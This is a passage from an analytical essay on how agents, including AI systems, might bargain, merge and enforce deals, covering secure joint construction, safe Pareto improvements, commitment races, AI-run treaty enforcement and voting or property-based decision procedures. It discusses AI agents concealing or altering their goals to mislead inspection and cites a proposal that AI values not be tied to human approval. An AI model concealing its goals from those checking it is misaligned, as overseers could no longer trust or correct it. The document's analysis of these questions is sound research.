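Tim Freeman's idea of secure joint construction addresses this last problem. A party that wants to prove what program it runs agrees to be replaced by a successor. Both sides watch the successor being built and check its code. The old version then gives the successor all its resources and shuts down. Two parties could merge this way by building a single successor that maximises the weighted sum they have agreed on. Neither could renege afterwards, because both would have handed over their resources and shut down.

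But the parties can write down a weighted sum of their goals only if they can state those goals. This is easy for a program with an explicit utility function. A neural network's goals may be spread across a vast number of connections that nobody knows how to interpret. Firms are an easier case because profit is a rough but readable summary of many firms' goals, and firms do merge. A country whose citizens disagree about what it should do has no such summary.

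A party may also change its goals before the inspection. Under the Nash solution, Bob gets only 3.33 hours because he is risk-averse. If he first changed his utility function to value every hour equally, as Alice does, he would get 5. The inspection would not reveal a lie, because the new function would be his actual one. He would also give up little by changing, since he would still want more hours.

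One remedy is to base the merger on the goals each party had originally, which the other might infer from records of how it was built or trained. A very intelligent agent might guess well, but its counterpart may be equally intelligent and working just as hard to mislead it. If the records show that a party's behaviour changed, the other may be unable to tell whether its goals changed or it merely learned to hide them. Agents could instead develop ways to inspect each other's internal workings, on condition that both allow it. Inspection would expose a concealed goal, but it would expose Bob's manoeuvre only if it also showed what he used to want.

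### Promises that others can check afterwards

A promise about behaviour is easier to verify than a promise about goals. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study commitments that anyone can check afterwards by watching what the players did. They use these commitments to achieve a safe Pareto improvement, which is a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off, however they would have played the original, and makes someone better off in at least one case. The players therefore don't have to predict how the original game would have ended.

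In their example, two countries dispute a sea route that melting ice has opened. Each country has undisputed territory at its own end, and the disputed part between them makes up most of the route. Each can claim the disputed part or the whole route, and can back its claim with its navy or just an announcement. Claiming the whole route is a mistake for either country, whatever the other does, so by default both claim only the disputed part. If one sends its navy and the other makes an announcement, the country that sent its navy wins control. If both make announcements, they share control, and if both send their navies, they go to war.

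A country that expects its rival to back down expects a payoff close to 5. If both countries expect this, no single outcome can satisfy them both, because their payoffs never total more than 7. They can still agree to play a "token game". Each secretly writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. They have already agreed which real actions, or lottery over real actions, will follow each combination.

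| What the countries choose | Payoffs in the original game | Expected payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose an announcement | 2 and 2 | 3.2 and 3.2 |
| One chooses its navy, the other an announcement | 5 and 0 | 5 and 2 |
| Both choose their navies | −10 and −10 | −4 and −4 |

If only one country writes "navy", both then claim the whole route. With a two-thirds chance, the country that wrote "navy" sends its ships and gets 8, while the other makes an announcement and gets −1. With a one-third chance, they swap roles. On average, the country that wrote "navy" gets 5 and the other gets 2. The pair gain because one country controlling the whole route gets more out of it than two countries would get from separate parts.

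The token game turns each original payoff *v* into 0.6*v* + 2. This changes only the scale of the utilities, so each country has the same reasons to write "navy" as it had to send one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore assume that the countries would make the same choices in both games. If they do, neither country can lose by switching to the token game. (The paper prints −5.5 for the case of two navies, but its own formula gives −4, which a coin toss between joint control and war over the disputed part would produce.)

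An observer needs to check only that the countries made the moves the lottery required, not what their leaders were thinking. But the country that draws −1 would still like to back out, so something has to punish a breach. Sauerberg and Oesterheld expect courts or the fear of a bad reputation to keep that country in the deal.

Token games also work in fewer disputes than the example suggests. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that no token game can help two players if at least two of the results that might otherwise occur are already efficient. The new game would have to leave both results as they were. A formula that multiplies and adds can leave two different payoffs unchanged only if it leaves all payoffs unchanged, so it cannot make a war less harmful. Many disputes are of this kind. If Alice and Bob each demand a large share of the machine and one gives way, every hour is used whoever wins,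 so both results are efficient.

The players have more options if they can credibly reveal what they would have done. They can then agree to replace only the wasteful outcomes, so a safe Pareto improvement exists whenever the original game could have ended in a wasteful outcome. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a version in which the parties bargain as they would have anyway, but if the talks fail, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

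If war would be less harmful, both sides may demand more. Each will therefore want proof that the other is making the same demands it would have made without the arrangement, but nobody can tell this from behaviour alone. The Center on Long-Term Risk is still studying whether the two sides can do without such proof. They may also prefer different safe improvements, and would then have to bargain over which one to adopt.

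### The race to commit first

The power to make binding commitments can also cause conflict. In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, so each wants to do it first. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If each learns of the other's commitment only after a delay, both may commit to 60% before learning that their demands are incompatible.

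Both parties would do better if they took time to think, but each risks the other committing first. Macé and colleagues worry that this pressure could lead early AI systems to bind themselves before they have thought of important possibilities. Even looking at the other side's terms can put a party at a disadvantage. Alice can demand more from Bob if she can see that he read her commitment before choosing his own, because reading it suggests that he is ready to adapt.

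A race to commit can end badly even if both parties only want to be fair. Suppose Alice binds herself to refuse anything less than her Nash share of 6.67 hours. Bob thinks the Kalai–Smorodinsky split is fair and binds himself to refuse anything less than his 3.82 hours under that rule. Together they demand 10.49 hours of machine time when only ten are available, so neither gets any.

Bob could avoid this by sometimes accepting unfair demands. If he thinks Alice's fair share is 6.18 hours and she demands 6.67, he can accept with a probability just below 6.18/6.67, or about 93%. She then expects slightly less than 6.18 hours, so she gains nothing by committing to the higher demand, however early she does it. This policy also greatly reduces the harm from an honest disagreement about fairness, since they would lose the machine about 7% of the time instead of always.

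The policy removes the reward for racing only if Alice foresees it. If she bound herself before she knew how Bob would respond, she will keep demanding 6.67 hours and they will sometimes lose everything. She might also have expected most people she met to give in, in which case the commitment could have been worthwhile on average. Bob's policy is also a commitment, and he has to make it before her demand tempts him to accept for certain. So the reply shows how sensible agents could avoid a race if they expect each other to be sensible, but not that they will have worked this out before they commit themselves.

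Safe Pareto improvements would limit the damage from a clash without requiring agreement on what is fair. But they too depend on timing, because a party that has already bound itself to fight whenever talks fail may be unable to adopt one. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore wants AI developers to avoid commitments that would rule out these improvements, such as a rule that an AI may never change its values without human approval. If a war had killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI could not adopt a harmless substitute goal for its enemies to threaten.

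### Enforcing a deal between great powers

Forethought proposes several ways to enforce an even split of future resources between the United States and China. A power that breaks the deal returns to the gamble it gave up by signing, in which it ends up with either everything or almost nothing. On Forethought's figures, about an 8% chance of failure is enough to deter a cautious power from breaking the deal, so an enforcement system can be quite unreliable and still work if both powers are cautious.

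One proposal is balanced growth, in which both powers expand in proportion and each responds to small violations by the other. Forethought says this requires that each can observe the other's resources and capabilities, that no single breach can be decisive, and that both care enough about future cooperation. Patient farmers can enforce their deals in the same way. Arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union used some of the same methods. The two countries checked each other's nuclear forces by satellite and inspection, and limited their missile defences so that neither could attack without fear of retaliation.

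The hardest condition to meet is that no single breach can be decisive. The deal is valuable because one power might otherwise gain an overwhelming lead, and Forethought acknowledges that the technology for such a lead may be easy to develop in secret. Fearon's argument about sudden shifts in power then applies: a power that fears a breakaway may act first even if it would rather keep the agreement.

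A more modest deal could have an expiry date, or cover only the resources that the powers expect to use in the next 20 years or so. Such a deal is less risky to sign, since neither side can be sure what it will want later. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, when its signatories would know more about the continent's resources.

But a short deal loses much of the insurance. If one power had become the clear favourite by the time the deal expired, it would demand well over half in the next one. Both powers would know this in advance, so they might spend the years before then racing for a better position. Expiry dates therefore work better when the parties expect to learn about their own needs than when they expect to learn who is stronger.

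Forethought also suggests that each power could authorize AI systems to retaliate, even when retaliation would no longer benefit anyone. These systems could match their response to the size of the breach, unlike the Soviet "Dead Hand" system for launching a nuclear counterattack. Each power could also install systems that would damage its own assets if it broke the deal.

Such systems would have to be open to inspection, but Forethought notes that a rival might struggle to confirm what they would do. A party could also use one to enforce a one-sided demand for more, so their arrival might start a race to commit first. The two sides would need to settle the terms of a treaty before either switched its system on. The treaty would also need a way to correct false alarms, although a system that officials can easily override deters less.

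A third party built by both powers would avoid part of this problem, because neither would have to trust a device that the other had built alone. Forethought imagines an impartial military force controlled by AI systems that both sides helped to design and that are bound to the terms of the deal. In the past, any enforcer strong enough to control great powers would have been very tempting to capture, but Forethought hopes that AI controllers could be tamper-proof and easy to verify.

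This is close to secure joint construction, except that the powers continue to exist and keep most of their resources. They could therefore try to corrupt the enforcer later, or defeat it while it was still weak. Both would also have to read the goals of the system they had built, which they couldn't do if those goals lay in a network that nobody can interpret. Forethought's other suggestion, that the powers gradually combine functions and come to depend on each other, would require less advanced technology. The early members of what became the European Union did this with trade and competition policy, partly to make another war between them harder to imagine. But this took decades, and a fast-moving contest over AI might not leave that much time.

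## Must a merged agent maximise a single utility function?

Two parties who can safely build a joint successor still have to decide what it will aim for. The standard answer, based on Harsanyi's theorem, is a weighted sum of their utilities. In March 2025, Ngo used an example about cake to argue that this gives the parties too few options.

### Dividing cake by weights

Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake linearly, so the tenth cake adds as much to their utility as the first, and they build a merged agent to divide ten cakes. If the agent puts even slightly more weight on one person's utility than on the other's, it gives that person all ten. If the weights are equal, every division gives the same total utility, so the agent is indifferent.

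Alice and Bob would each refuse to join an agent that favoured the other. Ngo objects to equal weights because the smallest extra consideration then decides everything. Suppose the agent is told to divide the 10 cakes evenly whenever it is indifferent, but 1% of whatever it sends to Bob spoils on the way. An even division now gives Alice 5 cakes and Bob 4.95, for a total of 9.95, while sending everything to Alice gives a total of 10. The agent therefore sends all the cakes to Alice and none to Bob, because dividing them evenly would waste 0.05 of a cake.

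Alice and Bob could instead toss a coin to decide which of them the agent will serve. Each would then expect five cakes. Ngo points out that an expected utility maximiser never prefers a lottery to all of its possible results, so an agent that preferred the toss to either result would not be one. The loser would also have a strong incentive to renege. Ngo thinks the deeper problem is that nothing in the merged agent protects Alice's and Bob's interests separately. This makes merging risky if they can't consider every situation in advance.

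Alice and Bob might want to give the agent fairness as an extra goal. Suppose it prefers five cakes each to all ten going to either person. The independence axiom then implies that it prefers five each to a coin toss for all ten. But Alice and Bob are both indifferent between these options, since each expects five cakes either way. If the agent's preference is strong enough, it will choose 4.9 cakes each over the toss, although both of them would rather have the toss. So an agent that obeys independence and values an even split for its own sake will sometimes overrule a preference that Alice and Bob share.

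### Three replies

One reply is that Ngo's example seems unfair only because few people have linear preferences. Most of us would hate to risk getting no cake, because the first slice matters more than the last. Someone with linear utility cares only about the average. Suppose that each month either person is equally likely to be the cheaper one to supply, and the agent's budget buys 11 cakes for that person or 10 for the other. If the agent splits the budget evenly, each person averages 5.25 cakes a month. If it spends everything on the cheaper person, as equal weights require, each averages 5.5. Both should prefer this, even though one of them gets nothing each month.

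Ngo agreed, but answered that such deals fail once the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. In this case, Alice and Bob would each have a reason to make the other look expensive to supply. Another weakness is that Alice and Bob set the weights before either had thought of spoilage, which is why Bob did badly. If both had known that spoilage was as likely to affect Alice's cakes as Bob's, the agent's rule would have been a fair bet.

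Other critics appealed to efficiency. If a planned merger is not on the Pareto frontier, some other merger would be better for both AIs. As the first section showed, every point on the frontier of a convex set maximises some weighted sum. The AIs therefore have to bargain over the weights, but they have no reason to build anything other than an expected utility maximiser. If the frontier is flat, as it is for the cakes, they can toss a coin before they build the new agent. They could reproduce a 60–40 split by giving Alice a 60% chance of an agent that serves only her. The agent never has to prefer a lottery, because the toss happens before it exists.

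The same method works for all-or-nothing goals. Suppose one AI wants at least 60% of the accessible universe turned into paperclips, another wants at least 60% turned into staples, and neither places any value on a smaller share. A merged agent would have a 99% chance of success if it pursued staples and a 98% chance if it pursued paperclips. If it weighted the two goals equally, it would always pursue staples, so the paperclip AI would refuse to merge. If the AIs first tossed a fair coin to choose the merged agent's goal, the paperclip AI would have a 49% chance of success, and it should agree to merge if its chance in a fight would be lower.

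Finally, the parties don't need to flip a coin if the frontier is curved. With Bob's square-root utility for machine time, a weight of 3.65 determines a single division of the hours. Agents who care about many things will probably have curved frontiers too, so the critics regard the cakes as a special case.

However, the frontier's curvature matters. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same utility function, the number of cakes raised to some power below 1, and the agent gives Bob 10% more weight than Alice. If the power is 0.5, Bob gets 55% of the cakes. If it is 0.9, he gets 72%, and if it is 0.99, he gets almost all of them. Agents with nearly linear utility functions can therefore avoid the coin, but a small mistake in the weights still leaves one of them with far too few cakes.

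### Mergers that the parties would refuse

Ngo's main answer to the argument from efficiency is that the parties may be unable to build an efficient merger that both would accept. He gives the example of a marriage in which the efficient plans all require consistent decisions. If the spouses divide up the decisions, their decisions will sometimes conflict. It would be more efficient for one spouse to decide everything and give proper weight to the other's wishes. But once that spouse has all the power, nothing makes them keep giving the other's wishes that weight.

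Suppose an honest dictatorship by Alice would be worth 8 to each spouse and separate responsibilities would be worth 7 to each. If Alice took charge and then served only herself, Bob would get 1. He should accept her rule only if he is at least 86% sure that she will keep her word. Ngo thinks countries put up with the inefficiencies of democratic competition because they face the same risk that a ruler will serve only themselves. He concludes that if parties can only combine existing agents in certain ways, efficiency is the wrong standard of rationality.

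Secure joint construction would solve the problem if each party could read the other's goals, because neither would have to hand power to the other. A group may not even need a central decision-maker. For example, under ideal conditions, including perfect competition and no hidden information, market trade leads to an efficient outcome without anyone reporting a utility function to a planner. One of Ngo's critics concludes that Ngo confuses how a group reaches an outcome with the outcome itself. On this view, whatever keeps a group from being efficient also makes it less like a single agent.

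Ngo's conclusion seems stronger than he needs. Bob can reject Alice's rule and still care about efficiency, because he can look for the best arrangement among those they could build. If the couple can draw lots between these arrangements and be bound by the result, the possible pairs of expected utilities again form a convex set. The arrangement they choose then maximises some weighted sum of their expected utilities among the arrangements they could have built. But this applies only to their choice of arrangement. If they choose separate responsibilities, their later decisions need not maximise any single utility function.

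### Garrabrant's couple

Scott Garrabrant, who studies the mathematics of rational agents, goes further and rejects the independence axiom. His example is a married couple, also called Alice and Bob, deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so if these were the only options, they would move to Boston.

Bob then hears that he has an 80% chance of a job offer in California. He would like California far more than either city, while Alice likes it about as much as Boston. They agree to go there if the offer comes. Since Bob already does so well on average from the chance of California, they decide that it would be fair to go to Atlanta if the offer falls through.

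The couple therefore prefer Boston to Atlanta, but prefer "California if possible, otherwise Atlanta" to "California if possible, otherwise Boston". The two plans differ only in the fallback city, so the couple violate independence.

For two parties with equal weight, Garrabrant's rule ranks plans in the same order as the product of the parties' expected utilities. The numbers below are illustrative and measure each spouse's gain over living apart.

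| Plan | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Boston | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 10.0 | 22.0 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 2.0 | 10.4 | 20.8 |

The product is higher for Boston on its own, but with these numbers it is higher for Atlanta as the fallback once the chance of California exceeds 20%.

If the offer falls through, the couple go to Atlanta because they agreed to, even though they would have chosen Boston if California had never come up. Garrabrant extends this to agreements that were never made. Suppose Bob already had the job and they had decided on California without discussing the other cities. Then the funding for the job disappears overnight. Garrabrant thinks they could reasonably ask what they would have agreed to if they had considered this possibility, and go to Atlanta because of that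 hypothetical agreement.

It's less clear that the couple need a merged agent that violates independence. Suppose their manager maximises Bob's utility plus a multiple of Alice's. With any multiple between 2 and 10, she will choose California if it's possible and Atlanta otherwise. The Nash solution gives a multiple of 4.5. This manager obeys independence because she would prefer Atlanta to Boston even if California had never been possible. The conflict arises only because the couple would have chosen a different multiple in that case.

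### Why the Nash product conflicts with independence

The ten cakes are a simple example of the conflict. If Alice gets them all, the product of the expected utilities is 10 × 0 = 0, and it is also 0 if Bob gets them all. If a fair coin toss decides who gets them, each has an expected utility of 5, so the product is 25. The toss therefore has a strictly higher product than either of its outcomes.

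An agent that obeys independence cannot prefer the toss both to giving Alice everything and to giving Bob everything. Giving Alice everything is the same as "half a chance for Alice, half for Alice", and the toss is "half a chance for Alice, half for Bob". These differ only in their second half, so if the agent prefers the toss, independence implies that it prefers giving Bob everything to giving Alice everything. By the same reasoning, if it prefers the toss to giving Bob everything, it must prefer giving Alice everything to giving Bob everything, which contradicts the first preference.

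*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) uses this argument to show that no arbitrator who obeys the axioms can have a ranking that always puts the Nash solution first. The same is true of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and any other efficient rule that gives equal utilities in symmetric problems. The paper presents the result as well known and cites work on it from the 1960s to the 1980s. An arbitrator who weighted Alice and Bob equally could still toss the coin, but only to break a tie.

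Garrabrant concludes from conflicts like this that the axiom should be dropped, while Peitler and Schlag would drop the bargaining rules instead. They recommend that an arbitrator rescale each party's utility to be 0 at the disagreement point and 1 at the best result that party could get from any agreement acceptable to everyone. The arbitrator then adds up the rescaled utilities. This arbitrator would be indifferent between all divisions of the cakes, so the proposal doesn't resolve Ngo's objection.

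However, it does produce something like the couple's reversal. If only the two cities are available, Atlanta scores 3/3 + 2/4, or 1.50, and Boston scores 2/3 + 4/4, or 1.67. When California is also available, Bob's best result rises to 12, so his utilities for the two cities count for less. Atlanta then scores higher than Boston, 1.17 to 1.00. The arbitrator satisfies independence within each set of options, but her weights change when the set changes.

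For policymakers who face a series of decisions, Peitler and Schlag prefer a second rule, which sets the scale once using every alternative possible in the setting, including those not currently available. The couple would then rank Atlanta above Boston whatever happened to the offer. This rule suits a merged agent that has to last, but the parties must agree on which alternatives count as possible. Peitler and Schlag warn that someone who could choose the context for each case could justify almost any decision.

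### Can the couple stick to their plan?

Agents that violate independence have a reputation for making plans and then abandoning them, as Etchart-Vincent notes in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework* (2002). Suppose the couple start with Boston as their fallback. A trader charges them a penny to change it to Atlanta, which they prefer while California is still possible. California then falls through. If they now compare only the two cities, they will pay another penny to go to Boston, and so will have paid twice to end up with their original fallback.

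The essay *On The Independence Axiom* explains the logic with a result that Peter Hammond published in 1988. He showed that an agent must satisfy independence if it always carries out its plans and if its choice at each point depends only on what is still possible. The couple can carry out their plan and avoid the second payment by giving up only the latter condition. They refuse to switch because the California job was part of the bargain, even though it is no longer possible. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. Garrabrant compares it to updatelessness and claims that the usual arguments for expected utility are based on the mistaken assumption that agents stop caring about possibilities that have been ruled out.

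The couple could also predict that they would choose Boston later and plan for it now. They would then never abandon a plan, but their plan would have a product of 20.8 when they could have had 22.0. They might even pay someone to make Boston unavailable.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends each axiom of expected utility theory by showing how an agent that violates it could lose money for nothing, and he rejects resolute choice. A reader of *On The Independence Axiom* summarises his objection as a dilemma. When the time comes to act, a resolute agent either goes against its own preferences, which seems irrational, or has changed them to fit the plan, and so no longer has the preferences it wanted to defend. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) disputes this kind of criticism. It argues that if an agent values how its chances are distributed for its own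 sake, its behaviour over time doesn't show that it is irrational.

The dilemma seems less serious for a couple than for one person. When Bob goes to Atlanta, he is keeping a promise to someone else, and people often have good reason to do that even when they would rather not. But Boston is still worth 4 to him and Atlanta only 2, so he would gain by reopening the deal. Resolute choice explains how the couple could avoid losing money to the trader by sticking to their plan, but it gives Bob no new incentive to do so.

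### Should the outcomes include the history?

Many defenders of independence would say the couple never violated it. "Atlanta after a failed job offer" and "Atlanta when there was never an offer" can count as different outcomes, and the couple may rank each against Boston as they like. A parent who tosses a coin to decide which child gets a car may similarly prefer "my son gets it after a fair toss" to "my son gets it because I chose him".

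*On The Independence Axiom* objects that this makes the axiom unfalsifiable, since any apparent violation disappears if we describe the outcomes in enough detail. The axiom then can't show that anybody is irrational. The objection is right about the axiom alone, but Harsanyi's theorem also has a Pareto condition, which limits how much redescribing outcomes can help a merged agent.

If Alice and Bob care only about where they live, each is indifferent between Atlanta after a failed offer and Atlanta without one, and the same is true of Boston. By the Pareto condition, the couple must be indifferent too, so they can't prefer Atlanta in one case and Boston in the other. Redescription therefore preserves independence only by giving up the Pareto condition, unless Alice or Bob cares about the history, for example because Bob would feel guilty about breaking his word. In that case, their utilities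 would already include the concern, and an ordinary weighted sum would take it into account.

Other critics accept that the couple violate the independence axiom and conclude that they have no collective preferences. On this view, the couple have only a decision rule, which may be useful even if it doesn't behave as a rational person's preferences would. Garrabrant replied by asking whether such critics think Bob has preferences and, if so, why a couple can't. If a person also contains competing parts, as Ngo and Garrabrant suspect, it is harder to justify holding only individuals to the axiom. But much of this dispute is about what to call a preference, and the couple could follow the same plan either way.

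A more practical objection is that the couple's plan is wasteful if Bob can compensate Alice. Suppose they can transfer utility one for one. If they went to Boston after all, Bob would gain 2 and Alice would lose 1, so he could give her 1.5 and leave them both better off. Garrabrant agrees that they should do this when they can. He chose a decision as big as where to live because money might not make up for living in the wrong place.

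### What remains in dispute

The critics seem right about efficiency. If the parties can list the possible outcomes, share the same probabilities and bind themselves, they can reach any efficient agreement by maximising a weighted sum of their utilities, as long as they toss any coins and settle any ties in advance. Garrabrant's couple can carry out their plan, and Alice and Bob can share their cakes, without violating independence.

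The loser of the coin toss, the spouse with all the power and the husband who still wants Boston are all tempted to renege, which is an enforcement problem. Dropping the independence axiom would not remove these temptations, and a manager who maximised the Nash product would find it just as hard to get Bob to go to Atlanta.

Ngo's case is strongest when the agents fail to foresee something. Suppose the couple hire a manager before they hear about the job in California, and give Alice a weight of 1.9 because this leads to Boston. If the job is later offered and then falls through, the manager will send them to Boston, although they would have agreed on Atlanta if they had known about the job when they bargained. A manager who ranked whole plans by the product would switch to Atlanta. She would also have protected Bob when his cakes began to spoil, because the product falls to zero if either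 person gets nothing.

But to get Alice and Bob an average of 5.5 cakes, she would have to judge each month's choice as part of a plan made before anyone knew who would be cheaper to supply. If she maximised the product afresh each month, she would split the cake budget evenly, and they would average 5.25. If nobody had foreseen a cost, she would have to decide how likely it should have seemed at the start.

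This matters more in some cases than in others. If the California job disappears overnight, the couple would move to Atlanta under their hypothetical agreement as long as they would have given the job more than a 20% chance of surviving, so a rough guess is enough. But when the software update increased the machine's yield, any change in the probability would have changed Bob's allowance. Ngo would rather have the parties agree on a decision procedure that also works in situations they never considered.

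## Is it safer to agree on a procedure than on outcomes?

When Alice and Bob bargain over outcomes, they have to settle who gets what in every situation they may face. Ngo thinks parties can't do this in practice, and proposes that they bargain over a decision procedure instead. A complete plan can be efficient in every situation it covers, but it gives no guidance in any other. A weighted sum of utilities covers new situations too, but after the software update it gave Bob terms he would never have accepted if he had thought about them. Ngo wants each party to keep some control over decisions that nobody considered during the bargaining.

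He also wants the procedure to be incentive-compatible, so that nobody gains by lying. His simplest candidate procedures are putting each party in charge of one kind of decision, picking the decider at random, voting between two options, letting one party choose who decides, and using different methods for different decisions.

### Why a weighted sum rewards exaggeration

A manager who maximises a weighted sum needs to know the parties' utilities, and usually she can learn them only by asking. Suppose Alice and Bob's manager still puts a weight of 3.65 on Bob. If he reports his utilities truthfully, he gets 3.33 of the ten hours. If he overstates them all by 10%, he gets 4.03 hours, and if he overstates them all by 75%, he gets all ten. The manager could not detect the lie by watching his choices, because increasing all his utilities by the same percentage does not change his preferences.

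The manager could rescale both reports so that no hours counts as 0 and ten hours as 1. If she then weighted Alice and Bob equally, an honest Bob would get 2.5 hours. But he could claim that anything under nine hours is useless to him and that nine are as good as ten. He would then get nine hours, because giving him nine and Alice one would score 1.1, while giving Alice all ten would score 1.

If the parties can pay money, a planner can remove the reward for lying by charging each party for the effect of its report on the others. *An Incomplete Contract Perspective on Public Good Provision* (Martimort, De Donder and Billette de Villemeur, 2005) surveys what such payments can achieve. Suppose Carol and Dan are considering a well that costs $100 and is worth $80 to her and $50 to him. The planner builds it if their reported values together cover the cost, and charges each farmer the cost minus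 the other's reported value, so Carol pays $50 and Dan pays $20. Neither can lower this charge by lying, because it depends only on what the other reports.

However, the two charges add up to $70, so somebody else has to find the remaining $30. Martimort and colleagues describe a version that balances the budget by averaging each party's charge over the values that the others might have. The parties would need probabilities for those values, which they won't have in an unforeseen situation. This version can also make people pay for a well they don't want. If everyone may refuse, then in general no set of payments always leads to the efficient decision. If the cost per person is above the lowest value that anyone might place on a project, the chance that a group of volunteers will fund it falls towards zero as the group grows, even when the project is worth building.

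### Cut-and-choose

Ngo's favourite example of an incentive-compatible procedure is having one person cut a cake in two and the other pick a piece, which requires neither payments nor reports. Suppose five of the machine's ten hours fall in the day and five at night. Alice values each day hour at 3 and each night hour at 1, and Bob values them the other way round, so the whole machine is worth 20 to each. If Alice divides the hours and puts 2.5 of each kind in each share, she is sure of 10. Bob picks the share he prefers, so he can't get less than 10 either.

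This safe cut is wasteful, since each would get 15 if Alice took the days and Bob the nights. Alice could offer a cut between days and nights, but if she was wrong about Bob and he preferred the days, she would get 5.

If she knows Bob's tastes, she can exploit them by putting 3.4 night hours in one share and everything else in the other. The 3.4 hours are worth 10.2 to Bob and the rest only 9.8, so he takes the 3.4 hours and leaves her with the rest, which she values at 16.6. Cut-and-choose guarantees each party half of the total by its own valuation, but a cutter who knows the other party's tastes can get more than half by cutting unevenly.

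Cut-and-choose still works well when a surprise changes how much there is to divide. After the software update, Alice and Bob could use it to divide the 40 hours, and if they regarded all hours as alike, Bob would get 20. But it only works on things that can be divided, so it would not have helped Garrabrant's couple choose between Atlanta and Boston.

### Majority voting

A majority vote can settle any yes-or-no question, including one that nobody had imagined when the group was formed. It also prevents a single member from holding up the group. With only two members, though, a majority means both of them, so voting can't settle anything they dispute.

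Suppose a third owner, Erin, joins Alice and Bob. A proposal to move the machine would gain Alice and Bob $100 each and cost Erin $500. It passes, although it leaves the three of them $300 worse off, because votes don't reflect how much each person cares. Erin does worst if Alice and Bob always vote together. If they don't, the three may never settle on how to divide things. For example, Alice and Bob can vote for five hours each and none for Erin. Erin can then offer Bob six hours and keep four, and Alice can break up that alliance by offering Erin five.

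Voters may gain by voting for an option other than their favorite when there are three options, but not when there are only two. Suppose nine voters each name one option and the most popular wins.

| Number of voters | Favourite | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Atlanta | California | Boston |
| 3 | Boston | California | Atlanta |
| 2 | California | Boston | Atlanta |

If everyone votes honestly, Atlanta wins with four votes. But the two Californians prefer Boston to Atlanta, and if they vote for Boston, it wins with five.

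Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that a better voting rule can't fully solve this problem. Their theorem covers rules that pick one winner from the voters' rankings without using chance, when at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order. Any such rule that never rewards a false ranking is a dictatorship, in which one voter's favourite always wins.

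When the possible rankings are limited, the theorem still allows rules under which no one gains by lying. Suppose the three owners want the machine to run for 4, 8 and 12 hours a day, and each prefers numbers closer to their own. They can agree to use the middle request, 8. The owner who wants 12 hours gains nothing by asking for 24, because the middle request is still 8. But this works only while the options lie along a line, and an unforeseen event may add one that doesn't.

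### Random ballot

In a random ballot, each party names its favourite option, and one ballot drawn at random decides the outcome. Toby Newberry and Toby Ord recommended this method in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). In their imaginary parliament, each moral theory that a person finds plausible has delegates in proportion to her credence in it.

A random ballot gives a minority a share of the influence that a majority can't vote away. A party also never gains by naming anything but its true favourite, as long as the parties don't make deals. Gibbard proved in 1977 that when there are three or more options, any rule, with or without lotteries, must be a random ballot with fixed chances for each voter if it always picks an option that everybody ranks first and no voter can gain by giving a false ranking.

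The method handles surprises easily, because people can simply write a new option on their ballots. But it ignores everyone's second choice. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* gives an example with the same numbers as three of Jenny's options. Option A is worth 10 to the first theory and −10 to the second, C is the reverse, and B is a compromise worth 9 to both. If the person has 51% credence in the first theory and 49% in the second, a random ballot picks A or C and never B. Its expected value is only 0.2 to the first theory and −0.2 to the second.

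The delegates could agree to vote for B together, and Newberry and Ord's method encourages this kind of bargaining. But they would need open ballots or some other way to enforce the agreement. If the second delegate votes for B, the first can raise its expected value from 9 to 9.51 by switching back to A, which lowers the second's to −0.69. The second has the same incentive to break the agreement.

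Bargaining also rewards threats. Suppose the second delegate claims that its favourite is a new option D, which is worth −30 to the first. The second delegate actually likes D slightly less than C. Without a deal, the first delegate's expected value falls from 0.2 to −9.6, so it will concede more to avoid the ballot. Ngo acknowledges this problem.

When a random ballot settles one large decision, the loser is tempted to renege, as with the coin toss for ten cakes. The temptation is weaker when the parties use the ballot for many small decisions. A party with half the votes will win fewer than 40 of 100 ballots less than 2% of the time, and after a loss it can still expect to win about half of the later ballots.

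### Divided property and trade

Parties can also divide control in advance and then trade. Lloyd applies this idea to moral uncertainty by treating a person's moral theories as if each had property rights over part of her resources. In his main example, a banker has 60% credence in a theory that favours donations to global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. Lloyd thinks she should divide her donations 60 to 40.

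If a dollar does five times as much good, according to each theory, when it goes to that theory's favoured cause, a weighted sum would give global health all the money, just as unequal weights gave one person all the cakes. A Nash bargain can produce the 60–40 split, but not if one theory is more risk-averse than the other. Suppose the fallback is a lottery that gives health all the money with a 60% chance. If the health theory has square-root utility, like Bob, the lottery is worth only as much to it as 36% of the money for certain. With exponents of 0.6 and 0.4, the Nash solution then gives health only about 50%. Lloyd's approach avoids this penalty because what a theory owns doesn't depend on its risk aversion.

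Property protects each owner's share from the others' votes and reports. Trade can also recover some of the waste in a cautious division. If Alice and Bob each own 2.5 day hours and 2.5 night hours, Alice can trade her night hours for Bob's day hours, and each will have hours worth 15 instead of 10. Neither needs to know the other's utilities, because each can refuse a trade that would leave them worse off.

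The right to refuse can also block good trades. Suppose an hour is worth $4 to its owner and $6 to a buyer. If the buyer thinks the owner may value it at only $1, she may offer $3 and lose the deal. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when each side's value is private and neither can be sure that a trade would benefit them both, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can ensure that every worthwhile trade takes place.

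Dividing property works worst for funding things that everyone shares. Suppose ten parties have $1 each, and every dollar spent on a common project brings each of them 30 cents. If they all contribute, each gets $3. But a party that contributes alone gives up a dollar for 30 cents, so nobody contributes. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* recommends spreading power widely to increase the possible gains from trade, but warns against arrangements so fragmented that nothing can compel contributions. It suggests taxation as a remedy.

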